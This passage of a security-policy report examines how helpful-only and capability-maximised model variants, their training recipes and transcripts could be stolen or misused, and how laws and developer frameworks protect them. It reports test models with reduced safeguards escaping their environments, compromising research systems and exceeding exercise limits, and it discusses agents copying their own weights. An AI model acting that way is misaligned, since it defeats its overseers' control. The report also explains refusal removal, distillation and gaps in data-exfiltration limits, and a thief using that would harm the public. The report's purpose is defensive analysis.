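Transcripts are also much smaller than weights. Sixty million tokens of English would take up roughly 240 megabytes, while 2.8 trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. A limit on outgoing data that would prevent someone from copying the weights might still let them copy thousands of answers. Deleting old transcripts would reduce the risk but make past misuse harder to investigate. Anthropic could check its feedback platforms and cybersecurity tests only because it had kept the transcripts. Central logs like those Anthropic plans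 would help it catch insiders, but they could gather a lot of dangerous text in one place.

Where staff keep their notes also matters. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral did this under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

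Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral could not reach customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or weights. It also said that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, it said, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

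The intrusion therefore shows that an outsider can read a company's staff messages while its weights stay out of reach, but not how hard it would be to steal Anthropic's weights or reach a helpful-only endpoint. If an evaluator pasted a model's dangerous answer into a staff message, only the chat system's security would protect it. Ordinary messages could also help someone steal access later. The group that reached Mythos Preview needed information about Anthropic's habits to find the model, and got it from another company's breach.

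### Training data and methods

The data and code that a developer uses to make a model comply have limited value by themselves. A thief could use them to make an open-weight model comply, but people already do that with public methods. The data and code are worth more to someone who also has the released model's weights, because that person could repeat the developer's procedure instead of inventing one, and would probably lose less of the model's quality. In the earlier example, each percentage point of quality was worth $10 million to a state.

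A developer that secured its helpful-only weights but left the training recipe on an ordinary research system would therefore lose part of the benefit. The developer could not revoke a stolen recipe as it could a stolen key. The recipe could also stay useful longer than the weights it produced, since a thief could try it on the next model.

Some training data is dangerous by itself. Data that teaches compliance by demonstration contains harmful requests with full answers. OpenAI's method, which rewards the model for complying, may need fewer written answers, but it still needs requests and a way to score the responses. The specialist data for capability-maximised variants would probably be the most valuable to steal, because it is hard to assemble. A thief could use it to train any capable model whose weights they had.

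### Training another model on stolen answers

Someone with access to a model can also use its answers to train a different one, which is called distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report lists distillation among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases in the report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells to ordinary customers.

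Distilling a released model mainly transfers its skill at tasks it does not refuse. Any refusals the new model picks up are a minor obstacle, because whoever trains it has its weights and can remove them. The new model would still lack the answers on dangerous subjects that the released model would not give, which a helpful-only endpoint would also supply.

A patient thief could collect enough of a model's answers to train another model. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens of biology text when trying to restore filtered knowledge. At 50 tokens a second, five or six parallel streams would produce that much in two weeks. The comparison is loose because O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, whereas the thief would be using a model's answers, and the new model would learn the mistakes in them. The new model would also probably remain weaker than the original, especially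 at tasks that require long reasoning, unless the thief started with a strong open-weight model.

Distillation requires far more requests than asking for help with one project, so the developer has a better chance of noticing it. But an evaluation can also involve many thousands of runs, so a thief using an evaluator's key might not stand out during a busy week of testing. If the developer noticed only afterwards, it could cancel the key but not control the distilled model, which the thief could keep, copy and train further.

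## Who holds the variants and how they can be stored

How easily a thief could reach a helpful-only model depends partly on how many people and machines already have access to it. Developers don't publish a list of those people and machines, but their safety documents and government testers' announcements show that developers' own evaluation teams, private testing companies and government institutes use these variants, and that some variants run on research clusters. Most of the outside testers can probably log in to use a model but don't have its weights, though the public record leaves some doubt.

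### Inside the developer

Most copies probably never leave the company that made them, but that company can hold several. Anthropic had several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6 alone, each with its own weights. A single set of weights may also be stored as a master file, a backup and a compressed version that needs less computing power to run.

Developers would naturally store these files on a research cluster, a group of computers used to train and test models. Research clusters are generally harder to secure than the systems that serve customers, because researchers constantly run new code on them and evaluation teams need to switch between many versions of a model.

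An incident in July 2026 showed that research systems can have weaker protection than the public product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test with reduced safeguards left their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test rather than for weights, and OpenAI's account mentions no weight theft.

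OpenAI afterwards quarantined the research model's weights, began building more isolated test environments and tightened access to weights generally. It acknowledged that some internal evaluations had lacked its public products' safeguards. It had left some of them out deliberately, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. But monitoring a model's written reasoning still lets it attempt the task, and OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during testing.

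The incident also suggests that a developer has to consider the model itself as a possible thief. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to pay particular attention to channels through which an AI agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' current term for highly capable AI.) *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes the guidance as especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

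The guidance concerns agents that act without instructions, but much of it would also hinder a human intruder. For example, the agencies recommend giving each agent access only to what its task requires. An agent taking a virology test does not need to read the directory that holds its own weights, and if it has no access to that directory, someone who takes over the machine it is working on has none either.

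### Private evaluators

Developers hire outside companies for expertise they lack, and those companies often work for several developers. Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a mistake in the test environment had given the models access to the public internet, and that the same environment had led to related incidents with other labs' models. Meta reported a case at Irregular two days later, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. These were accidents, but they show how a thief who broke into one evaluator might find credentials for several developers' models.

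Individual outside testers have also had access to such models. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 of them used snapshots from various stages of its safety training over several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some of those snapshots still lacked some safety measures, so they were pre-mitigation models in the loose sense. GPT-4o was much less dangerous than today's models, and developers may now be more selective about who gets access.

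An evaluator could also misuse the model directly. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack. They regard this as an extreme case and argue that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably keep such risks manageable. They want evaluators to get more access than usual, because shallow access can leave dangerous abilities undiscovered.

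### Government institutes

The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and stated that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

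"Reduced or removed" could mean anything from a released model with its classifiers off to a fully helpful-only version. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more specific. Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. Anthropic also gave them helpful-only variants, which the institutes used to measure capabilities and to score harmful answers precisely. OpenAI likewise gave the UK institute helpful-only variants and switched off some of its other safeguards during testing.

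Access within a government can spread beyond the institute that signed the agreement. NIST says that evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. More participants would mean more logins, though people cleared for classified work have passed a background check.

Access can also shrink for reasons unrelated to theft. In July 2026 the British government told Parliament that UK AISI was receiving pre-release access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic then reportedly withheld the model from the institute while giving it to similar American organisations, which raised fears of protectionism. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*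 (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Excluding a tester closes one route for theft, but it also means losing one of the few outsiders able to check a developer's claims about its most dangerous models.

### Do evaluators get weights or an endpoint?

It is not public whether CAISI or UK AISI has ever held the weights of a closed model's helpful-only version. NIST says that developers "provide" models and Anthropic writes of "access", but either word could mean handing over the weights or allowing remote use. OpenAI did custom work to give UK AISI deeper customisation and security, which would fit a special endpoint but does not rule out a transfer of weights.

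Indirect evidence suggests that evaluators use helpful-only models through endpoints rather than receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues examined public evaluation reports and existing standards to classify the kinds of access that evaluators receive or could receive. They list helpful-only models under "black-box" access, in which an evaluator can send requests and read answers but cannot inspect the model's internals. They point out that even evaluators who need to see some of a model's internal activity can work through an endpoint or on the developer's premises, so the weights need not leave the developer's servers. A company that treats its weights as its most valuable secret also has little reason to send them out when remote access is enough.

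Classified testing is the main reason for doubt. Classified computer systems are generally cut off from the public internet, so an evaluator working inside one could not use a developer's ordinary endpoint. The developer might run the model in a data centre that the government has cleared for classified work, or install the weights on the government's own machines. Installing them there would create another copy to protect, although it would probably be harder to steal than a copy on most research clusters.

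Another possibility is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run a program without revealing its contents to the machine's operator. In principle, a government could use one to put secret questions to a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such privacy tools. Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become less cumbersome and more efficient for large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

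Serving a model through an endpoint does not always prevent leaks. Some evaluators can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these can reveal details such as the model's size. An evaluator with full access to the model's internal activity might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator with permission to train the model could also make a new helpful-only or capability-maximised variant on the developer's machines, so the developer has to keep track of variants it did not make.

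### What an extra copy adds to the risk

Suppose there are n copies of a variant's weights and each has the same probability p of theft in a given year. Suppose also that the copies are independent, so that the theft of one makes the theft of another neither more nor less likely. Each copy survives the year with probability 1 − p, and all of them survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

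1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of p, the chance that a given copy is stolen during the year, so this example uses an invented value of 2%. If a developer keeps one copy and sends copies to four outside evaluators, the chance that at least one of the five is stolen is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If it gives the evaluators logins instead, the chance of weight theft stays at 2%. If each login also has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one of the four is 7.8%, but the developer can cancel a stolen login.

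Copies on one network are not independent. An intruder who gains control of the network can probably reach all of them, so storing a tenth copy there gives that intruder no new opportunity. To allow for this, let c be the yearly chance that somebody takes over the whole network, and r the chance that a particular copy goes missing in some other way, for example because someone steals the disk it is on. The chance of at least one theft becomes:

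1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^n

With c at 1.5% and r at 0.5%, a single copy still has a risk of about 2%, but the risk grows more slowly as copies accumulate.

| Copies | Independent copies | All on one network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 10.9% |

An eleventh copy on the same network would raise the chance of a theft from 6.3% to 6.8%. If the developer put that copy at an outside company with its own 2% risk, the chance would rise to 8.2%. The number of separate organisations and networks that hold copies is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of files.

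The lower figures do not mean that a developer should store everything in one place. Losing ten identical files is no worse than losing one, but if the files are different variants, a thief could take the helpful-only model, the capability-maximised one and the data used to train them in a single break-in. If the ten files each had an independent 2% risk of theft, they would almost never all be stolen in the same year, but the chance of that is at least 1.5% on the shared network.

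Separate organisations are not fully independent either. They may use the same cloud provider or vulnerable software, and a breach at one can help a thief get into another. The Mercor hack, for example, reportedly helped people gain access to Mythos Preview.

A fair estimate also has to include the released model, which must run wherever the developer serves customers. Suppose it runs at 20 well-guarded sites, each with an independent 0.5% risk of theft per year. The chance that someone steals the released weights in a given year is then 9.5%. Adding three equally well-guarded copies of the helpful-only version raises the chance that at least one version is stolen to 10.9%. If those three copies are instead on less secure research systems, with a 2% risk each, the chance rises to 14.9%.

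Those totals capture nearly all the risk from a state that could remove the refusals itself, because it could use either version. A thief who could not remove them, or get someone else to, would need one of the three helpful-only copies. The chance of losing at least one of those is 1.5% if they are as well guarded as the released model and 5.9% if they are not. Careless storage of the variants would therefore raise weaker thieves' chances by the largest proportion.

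### Ways of storing a variant

A developer can reduce these risks by storing a variant more securely or keeping it for less time. But the more thoroughly the developer removes the variant from its systems, the harder it becomes to repeat an old test or investigate an incident.

| Storage choice | Thief it stops | Repeating a test | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full second copy | None by itself; keeping it offline stops most remote intruders | Exact | Investigators can run the original model |
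| Small add-on, stored apart | One who reaches only the add-on, or who has the main weights but cannot remove refusals | Exact, if the developer keeps the matching main weights | As for a full copy, on the same condition |
| Monitored endpoint | One who breaks into an evaluator looking for weights | Exact, while the developer keeps that version available | Logs also show who asked for what |
| Rebuilding when needed | One who arrives between builds and cannot use the recipe | Approximate | The rebuilt model may behave differently |
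| Deletion after testing | One who arrives after deletion and cannot remake the variant | Impossible without rebuilding | Saved records only |

### A full second copy

A complete second set of weights is the most convenient for researchers because they can run a new test on exactly the model they tested months earlier. UK AISI suggests testing models at intervals throughout their life, including after significant updates, and a fixed variant gives those tests a stable baseline.

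A file containing the model's full weights is the most convenient option for a thief, because it needs no further work. Encryption protects the file only while nobody is using it, since the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A developer that tests only occasionally could keep the encrypted file offline and store the key separately, which would delay each test but put the model beyond the reach of most remote intruders. Someone trusted with both the file and the key could still steal the model, so the developer might require two people to retrieve it.

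### A small add-on

A developer can sometimes store the difference between the released and helpful-only versions instead of a second full model. One training method that makes this possible is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Lermen and colleagues used to remove refusals from Llama 2.

Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights. A grid W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million of them. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

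W + BA

If B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns, together they contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many as W. At the same ratio, the add-on for a model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 9 gigabytes at one byte per number, compared with 2.8 terabytes for the model.

The add-on does nothing without the main weights. If the two are stored separately and each has an independent 2% annual risk of theft, the chance that both are stolen in the same year is 0.04%. That figure understates the risk, because a thief with the main weights could make another add-on, probably at modest cost. Separate storage is most useful against people who could copy files but not train a model. The add-on is also small enough that, like saved transcripts, it might get past a limit on outgoing data.

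The developer must also attach the add-on to the model that refuses, not to the helpful-only model. Keeping one helpful-only model and adding the refusals for customers would put the helpful-only weights on every server that ran the public product, and a thief could get rid of the refusals by leaving the add-on behind.

It is not publicly known whether any leading developer stores its variants this way. An add-on may not reproduce the results of OpenAI's reinforcement learning if that training changes the weights in ways too complicated for two thin grids to represent. An add-on would also be a poor fit for a helpful-only model that had separate post-training from the start, because that model would differ much more from the released version.

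### A monitored endpoint

An endpoint lets evaluators use a variant without adding copies of its weights. The developer still has to store the weights, so this option addresses theft from evaluators but not from the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to each evaluator's role, and records of who connected and what they did.

Expiry dates greatly reduce the risk of a working login being stolen. If a login has a 2% chance of theft over a year, one that expires after four weeks has a chance of about 0.16%. Four weeks is roughly the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice recommends for most outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, although evaluators often get much less. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by the British defence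 think tank RUSI, which held three workshops with 39 experts. The study found that without standard procedures for withdrawing access, evaluators may keep it indefinitely after they stop needing it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), who wrote the study, nevertheless recommend that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical testing.

Repeat tests require the developer to keep the same model version available behind the endpoint. Charnock and colleagues call this stable access and note that outsiders need it to replicate results. It does not require giving anyone permanent access, because an evaluator could return months later with a new temporary login.

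Monitoring works best when the evaluator and the developer share what they see. In late July 2026, UK AISI was testing models from OpenAI and another developer with their cyber classifiers switched off when some of the models went beyond the limits of the exercise. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3. No one had stolen a login, but a similar delay after a theft would have left OpenAI unaware for six days of a problem it could have ended by cancelling a key. OpenAI has since promised to set clearer rules for monitoring and for notifying it of incidents.

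A developer that records every request to its endpoint also collects the evaluator's test questions. A government may consider those questions secret, and an independent evaluator may not want the developer to train on them. The two sides could agree to log only the time, account and amount of text, but an investigator would then have less evidence.

### Rebuilding when needed

A developer can delete the variant between tests and keep only the main model's weights, the training data and the training procedure. Rebuilding the variant can be quick, at least for a basic helpful-only version like the one Murphy and colleagues made from GPT-4.1. A more carefully made version, or one with specialist training, would take longer and need more checks.

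The rebuilt model will probably not be identical to the original. Training involves random choices, and small differences can grow over a long run on many chips. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that even repeating the same method of removing refusals on the same model gives different refusal rates. If a test score rose after a rebuild, the evaluators would not know whether a better test had brought out more ability or the new variant refused less.

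The problem is worse for an investigation. Suppose a helpful-only model behaved strangely in March and the developer had deleted it by June. A rebuilt version might not repeat the behaviour, and nobody could tell whether the original model, the software around it or chance had caused it. The recipe can also be stolen, and a thief who took it along with the main weights could follow the same procedure to rebuild the model.

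### Deletion after testing

Deleting a variant shortens the time a thief has to find it, but only if the developer also deletes the backups, the compressed versions and any copies that evaluators hold. This is much easier if the evaluators only ever accessed the variant through an endpoint.

Deleting a variant can be a serious loss to investigators, because people often discover incidents months after they happen. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence is one of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. Saved transcripts and logs would meet part of that need, but they record only what the model did in situations that arose. Investigators who have the weights can change one detail of a situation and see whether the model does the same thing. If Anthropic had deleted the helpful-only Opus 4.5, it would also have had to rebuild that model before using it to audit its successor.

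For an ordinary helpful-only model, keeping an encrypted offline copy therefore seems better than deletion. The developer could restore it for new tests, open an endpoint for the people who need it, and close the endpoint when they finish. Keeping every snapshot this way would be harder to justify, especially those that nobody has used in a published result or an investigation.

### Who can remake a deleted variant

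A developer that deletes a helpful-only model can make another from the released weights, and so can a thief who has those weights and enough skill. In the earlier worked example, the helpful-only version was worth only slightly more to a state than the released one, so deleting it would hinder the state little if the released weights were just as easy to steal. Deletion would hinder the criminal group and the amateur more, because they were less able to remove the refusals themselves.

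A thief could not easily recreate some variants, such as a capability-maximised model or the unfiltered version of a filtered one, from the released weights alone. Deleting one of these variants, or locking it away offline, would protect much more than deleting an ordinary helpful-only model, provided that the developer also secured the data needed to make it again.

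## Which security rules cover the variants

Several laws and company policies deal with the theft of model weights, and they generally cover helpful-only models too. Only the European Union's code of practice mentions such models by name, and none of the main rules sets a specific level of protection for them that is higher than the released model's.

A rule that bases the level of protection on what a model can do without safeguards better reflects the risk of theft, because a thief with the weights could remove the model's refusals and would never encounter the developer's classifiers. If the rule considered only the version customers use, a developer could cite those safeguards to argue for weaker security.

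| Rule | What determines the protection | Does it name helpful-only models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model's capabilities, counting versions with few or no safeguards | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own published framework, which must cover "unreleased" weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own framework, as in California | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The model's capabilities, allowing for a thief who alters the weights | No, but it mentions less restricted internal tools |

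### RAND's five security levels

Some of these rules are partly based on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should usually keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
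| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe attackers, so a rule that uses them must also specify which weights need which level. The levels roughly match the thieves in the earlier worked example. SL1 should stop the amateur and SL3 should stop the criminal group, but a determined state might get past anything below SL5.

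The thieves who gain most from a helpful-only version are therefore the easiest to keep out. If a developer secured every copy at SL3, it would mainly have to worry about states, which can remove refusals themselves. But if it secured the released model at SL3 and kept the helpful-only version on a research cluster at SL2, a criminal group could probably steal only the helpful-only version, which it would prefer.

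### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts, is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

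The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would affect only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

Whether the rules cover the variants depends on the chapter's definition of "model". For most purposes, the word covers all the versions of a model that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions and any forms of them with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". Helpful-only and capability-maximised versions of a company's best model clearly fit this definition. An older helpful-only model that the company keeps for auditing its successors fits less clearly, because it is no longer among the most advanced. The company would have to consider whether that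 model still added to the overall risk.

In Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure, to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. This includes access through stolen logins as well as theft of the weights. The commitment applies throughout a model's life, including development before launch, when many helpful-only snapshots already exist, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. It exempts any model that is less capable than a model anyone can download.

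Measure 6.1 requires each company to specify which attackers it intends to keep out, based on its models' current and expected capabilities. The list must include insiders, a term that here also covers AI models that try to copy themselves. It must also include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's description of the outside attacker at SL3. Companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors". For the most capable current models, those should include states, but the Code sets no minimum strength for defences against them.

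Measure 6.2 requires companies to adopt the protections in Appendix 4, or substitutes that achieve the same objectives. They may phase these in as a model becomes more capable. Some of the protections suit the variants particularly well. A company must keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, which would include forgotten snapshots and backups. It must encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain them. If someone copies weights to a device outside the company's control, the system should raise an alert.

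Appendix 4 also limits which people and programs can reach the weights through software interfaces, and companies must recheck those permissions at least every six months. That interval is too long for logins to a helpful-only model. The security flaw that Anthropic found in April 2026 had given outsiders access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so a six-monthly check could easily have missed it. The Code sets only a minimum frequency, and a developer could check its most sensitive logins weekly with little effort.

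The interface rules are mainly meant to stop weights from leaking. One suggested measure is to limit how fast a model can produce output, which makes the weights harder to reconstruct or smuggle out. This limit would do little to stop someone who wants a few hundred answers about a pathogen. The general duty in Commitment 6 to prevent unauthorised access covers that case, but the detailed list contains less guidance for developers on how to handle it.

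### Giving evaluators the least restricted version

The *Code of Practice* mentions helpful-only models in Appendix 3.4, which covers testing. Evaluation teams must get adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The developer must also consider the security risks of this access and take suitable precautions.

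The words "if it exists" mean that no company has to make a helpful-only model, but other provisions make it hard to do without one. Under Appendix 3.2, the tests must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and some misusers could remove the refusals. Companies must also budget for finding and fixing refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. A helpful-only version is the obvious way to meet these requirements, but it gives the company another set of weights to protect.

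Making a helpful-only version for testing adds some risk of theft, but the benefit of testing is usually larger. A company cannot choose an adequate level of security without knowing what its model can do. Never making a helpful-only version would leave the company less informed and would not stop a skilled thief. The variant mostly adds exposure to less skilled thieves and to anyone who gets hold of a login, and the company can limit both.

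Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as internal teams, provided they are qualified and have appropriate information security. But a developer must not undermine their work by storing or analysing the text of their tests without express permission. This restriction protects evaluators' secret questions but makes it harder for the developer to notice that somebody else is using an evaluator's login. The developer could write permission to monitor into the agreement before testing begins.

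The Code also requires background checks for employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, might reasonably gain that ability, or can reach the systems that control it. This clearly covers an evaluator who receives a copy of the weights, but it may not cover one who only sends questions to a helpful-only endpoint, even though a malicious evaluator might need only the answers.

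The AI Office should at least know more about the variants than the public does. A company has to describe in its report the versions it uses and those it sells, how their safeguards differ, and what access it gave evaluators. Officials could probably tell from these reports whether an outside tester had a login or the weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", but the law sets no security standard of its own. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun training, a model using more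 than 10^26 computing operations.

New York has copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words about unreleased weights, but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment brought it closer to California's law, in part by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

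Neither law defines "unreleased". It could describe weights that the public cannot download, which would cover both a helpful-only model and a commercial model like Claude Fable. It could also describe the weights of a model that the company has not yet launched, in which case Fable's weights would stop being covered at launch. Both readings cover a helpful-only model that the company never sells. The broader reading makes more sense, because launching a product does not make the theft of its weights any less dangerous.

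When deciding what counts as a frontier model, both laws also add the computing used for the original model to that used for later fine-tuning. A company therefore could not exclude its helpful-only version on the grounds that making it took little computing.

Both laws tend to regulate models by what they can do. Companies' frameworks must include thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that results from storing or using a model, even if the developer never deploys it. But each company chooses its own thresholds and security measures, so a framework could comply whether it treats all the company's weights alike or gives the helpful-only version special protection.

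Giving an evaluator access to a helpful-only model does not count as deploying it under either law, as long as the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company therefore does not have to publish a transparency report about the helpful-only version. When it releases the ordinary version, it must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but it does not have to disclose which variants they used or how they accessed them.

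The reporting rules are the biggest weakness. In both California and New York, copying a model's weights without permission counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, causing more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer discovered that someone had taken its helpful-only model, these provisions might not require it to tell anyone until the theft had led to such harm. It would then have 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

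The *Code of Practice* is much stricter on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and the Code explicitly counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach. Its definition of exfiltration extends to "associated assets", which could include a LoRA add-on or the data used to train a model to comply. Early warning matters more for a helpful-only version than for the released one, because a thief can misuse the helpful-only version as soon as it is running.

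New York's law gives companies a financial reason to follow their own frameworks, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that had promised SL3 for all its weights could face a penalty for leaving a helpful-only copy on a poorly guarded research system. It would be harder to penalise a company that had promised only "appropriate" security, so the law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

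### What the companies promise

The state laws depend on companies' own frameworks partly because the frameworks came first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. It also notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

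In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers of certain highly capable models make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, "including via stolen or modified model weights". The models in question include any that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Because the recommendation covers modified weights, a developer could not meet it by pointing out that the model refuses dangerous requests, which a thief could train it to stop doing.

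Anthropic estimates that this would take security roughly in line with SL4, depending on which attackers remain outside any credible agreement between developers. Its own plan for models that could help create new weapons is less demanding. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard, applied to more kinds of misuse. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale and has no direct connection to RAND's.

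Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard's separate protections for products and for model weights. The product protections rely heavily on classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users. The weight protections are designed to stop non-state attackers by limiting outgoing data, controlling what software staff can install, and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. The product protections do not help a helpful-only model, which needs the weight protections at least as much as the released model does.

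Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, after the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to dangerous weapons. The company had not established that the model needed the stricter standard, but could not rule it out. Anthropic therefore based the level of protection on the model's measured capabilities, and did not lower it because of the model's tendency to refuse.

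OpenAI and Google DeepMind take a broadly similar approach. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls for testing models in a form that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and accepts that this may require a separate variant. The framework requires stronger security once a model reaches the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model, so the requirement would cover a variant built only for testing.

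The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework link dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. They recommend about SL2 for a model that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and higher levels for one that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 is low for a helpful-only model with such weapons or cyberattack abilities, because it is not designed to keep out a ten-person criminal group. A template framework from METR sets a minimum of SL3, with stronger security for models that pose greater risks.

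### Equal protection or tighter limits

These rules are compatible with two views. One is that every version of a capable model needs the same protection, because a thief can easily remove the refusals. The other is that the least restricted versions need tighter limits on who can use them.

The first view is right about weight theft by a state and about public leaks, since in both cases somebody will probably be able to remove the refusals. Extra security for the helpful-only version then achieves little if the released model's weights are less well protected. The view also discourages companies from treating refusals as a reason to spend less on securing their products, which would be dangerous.

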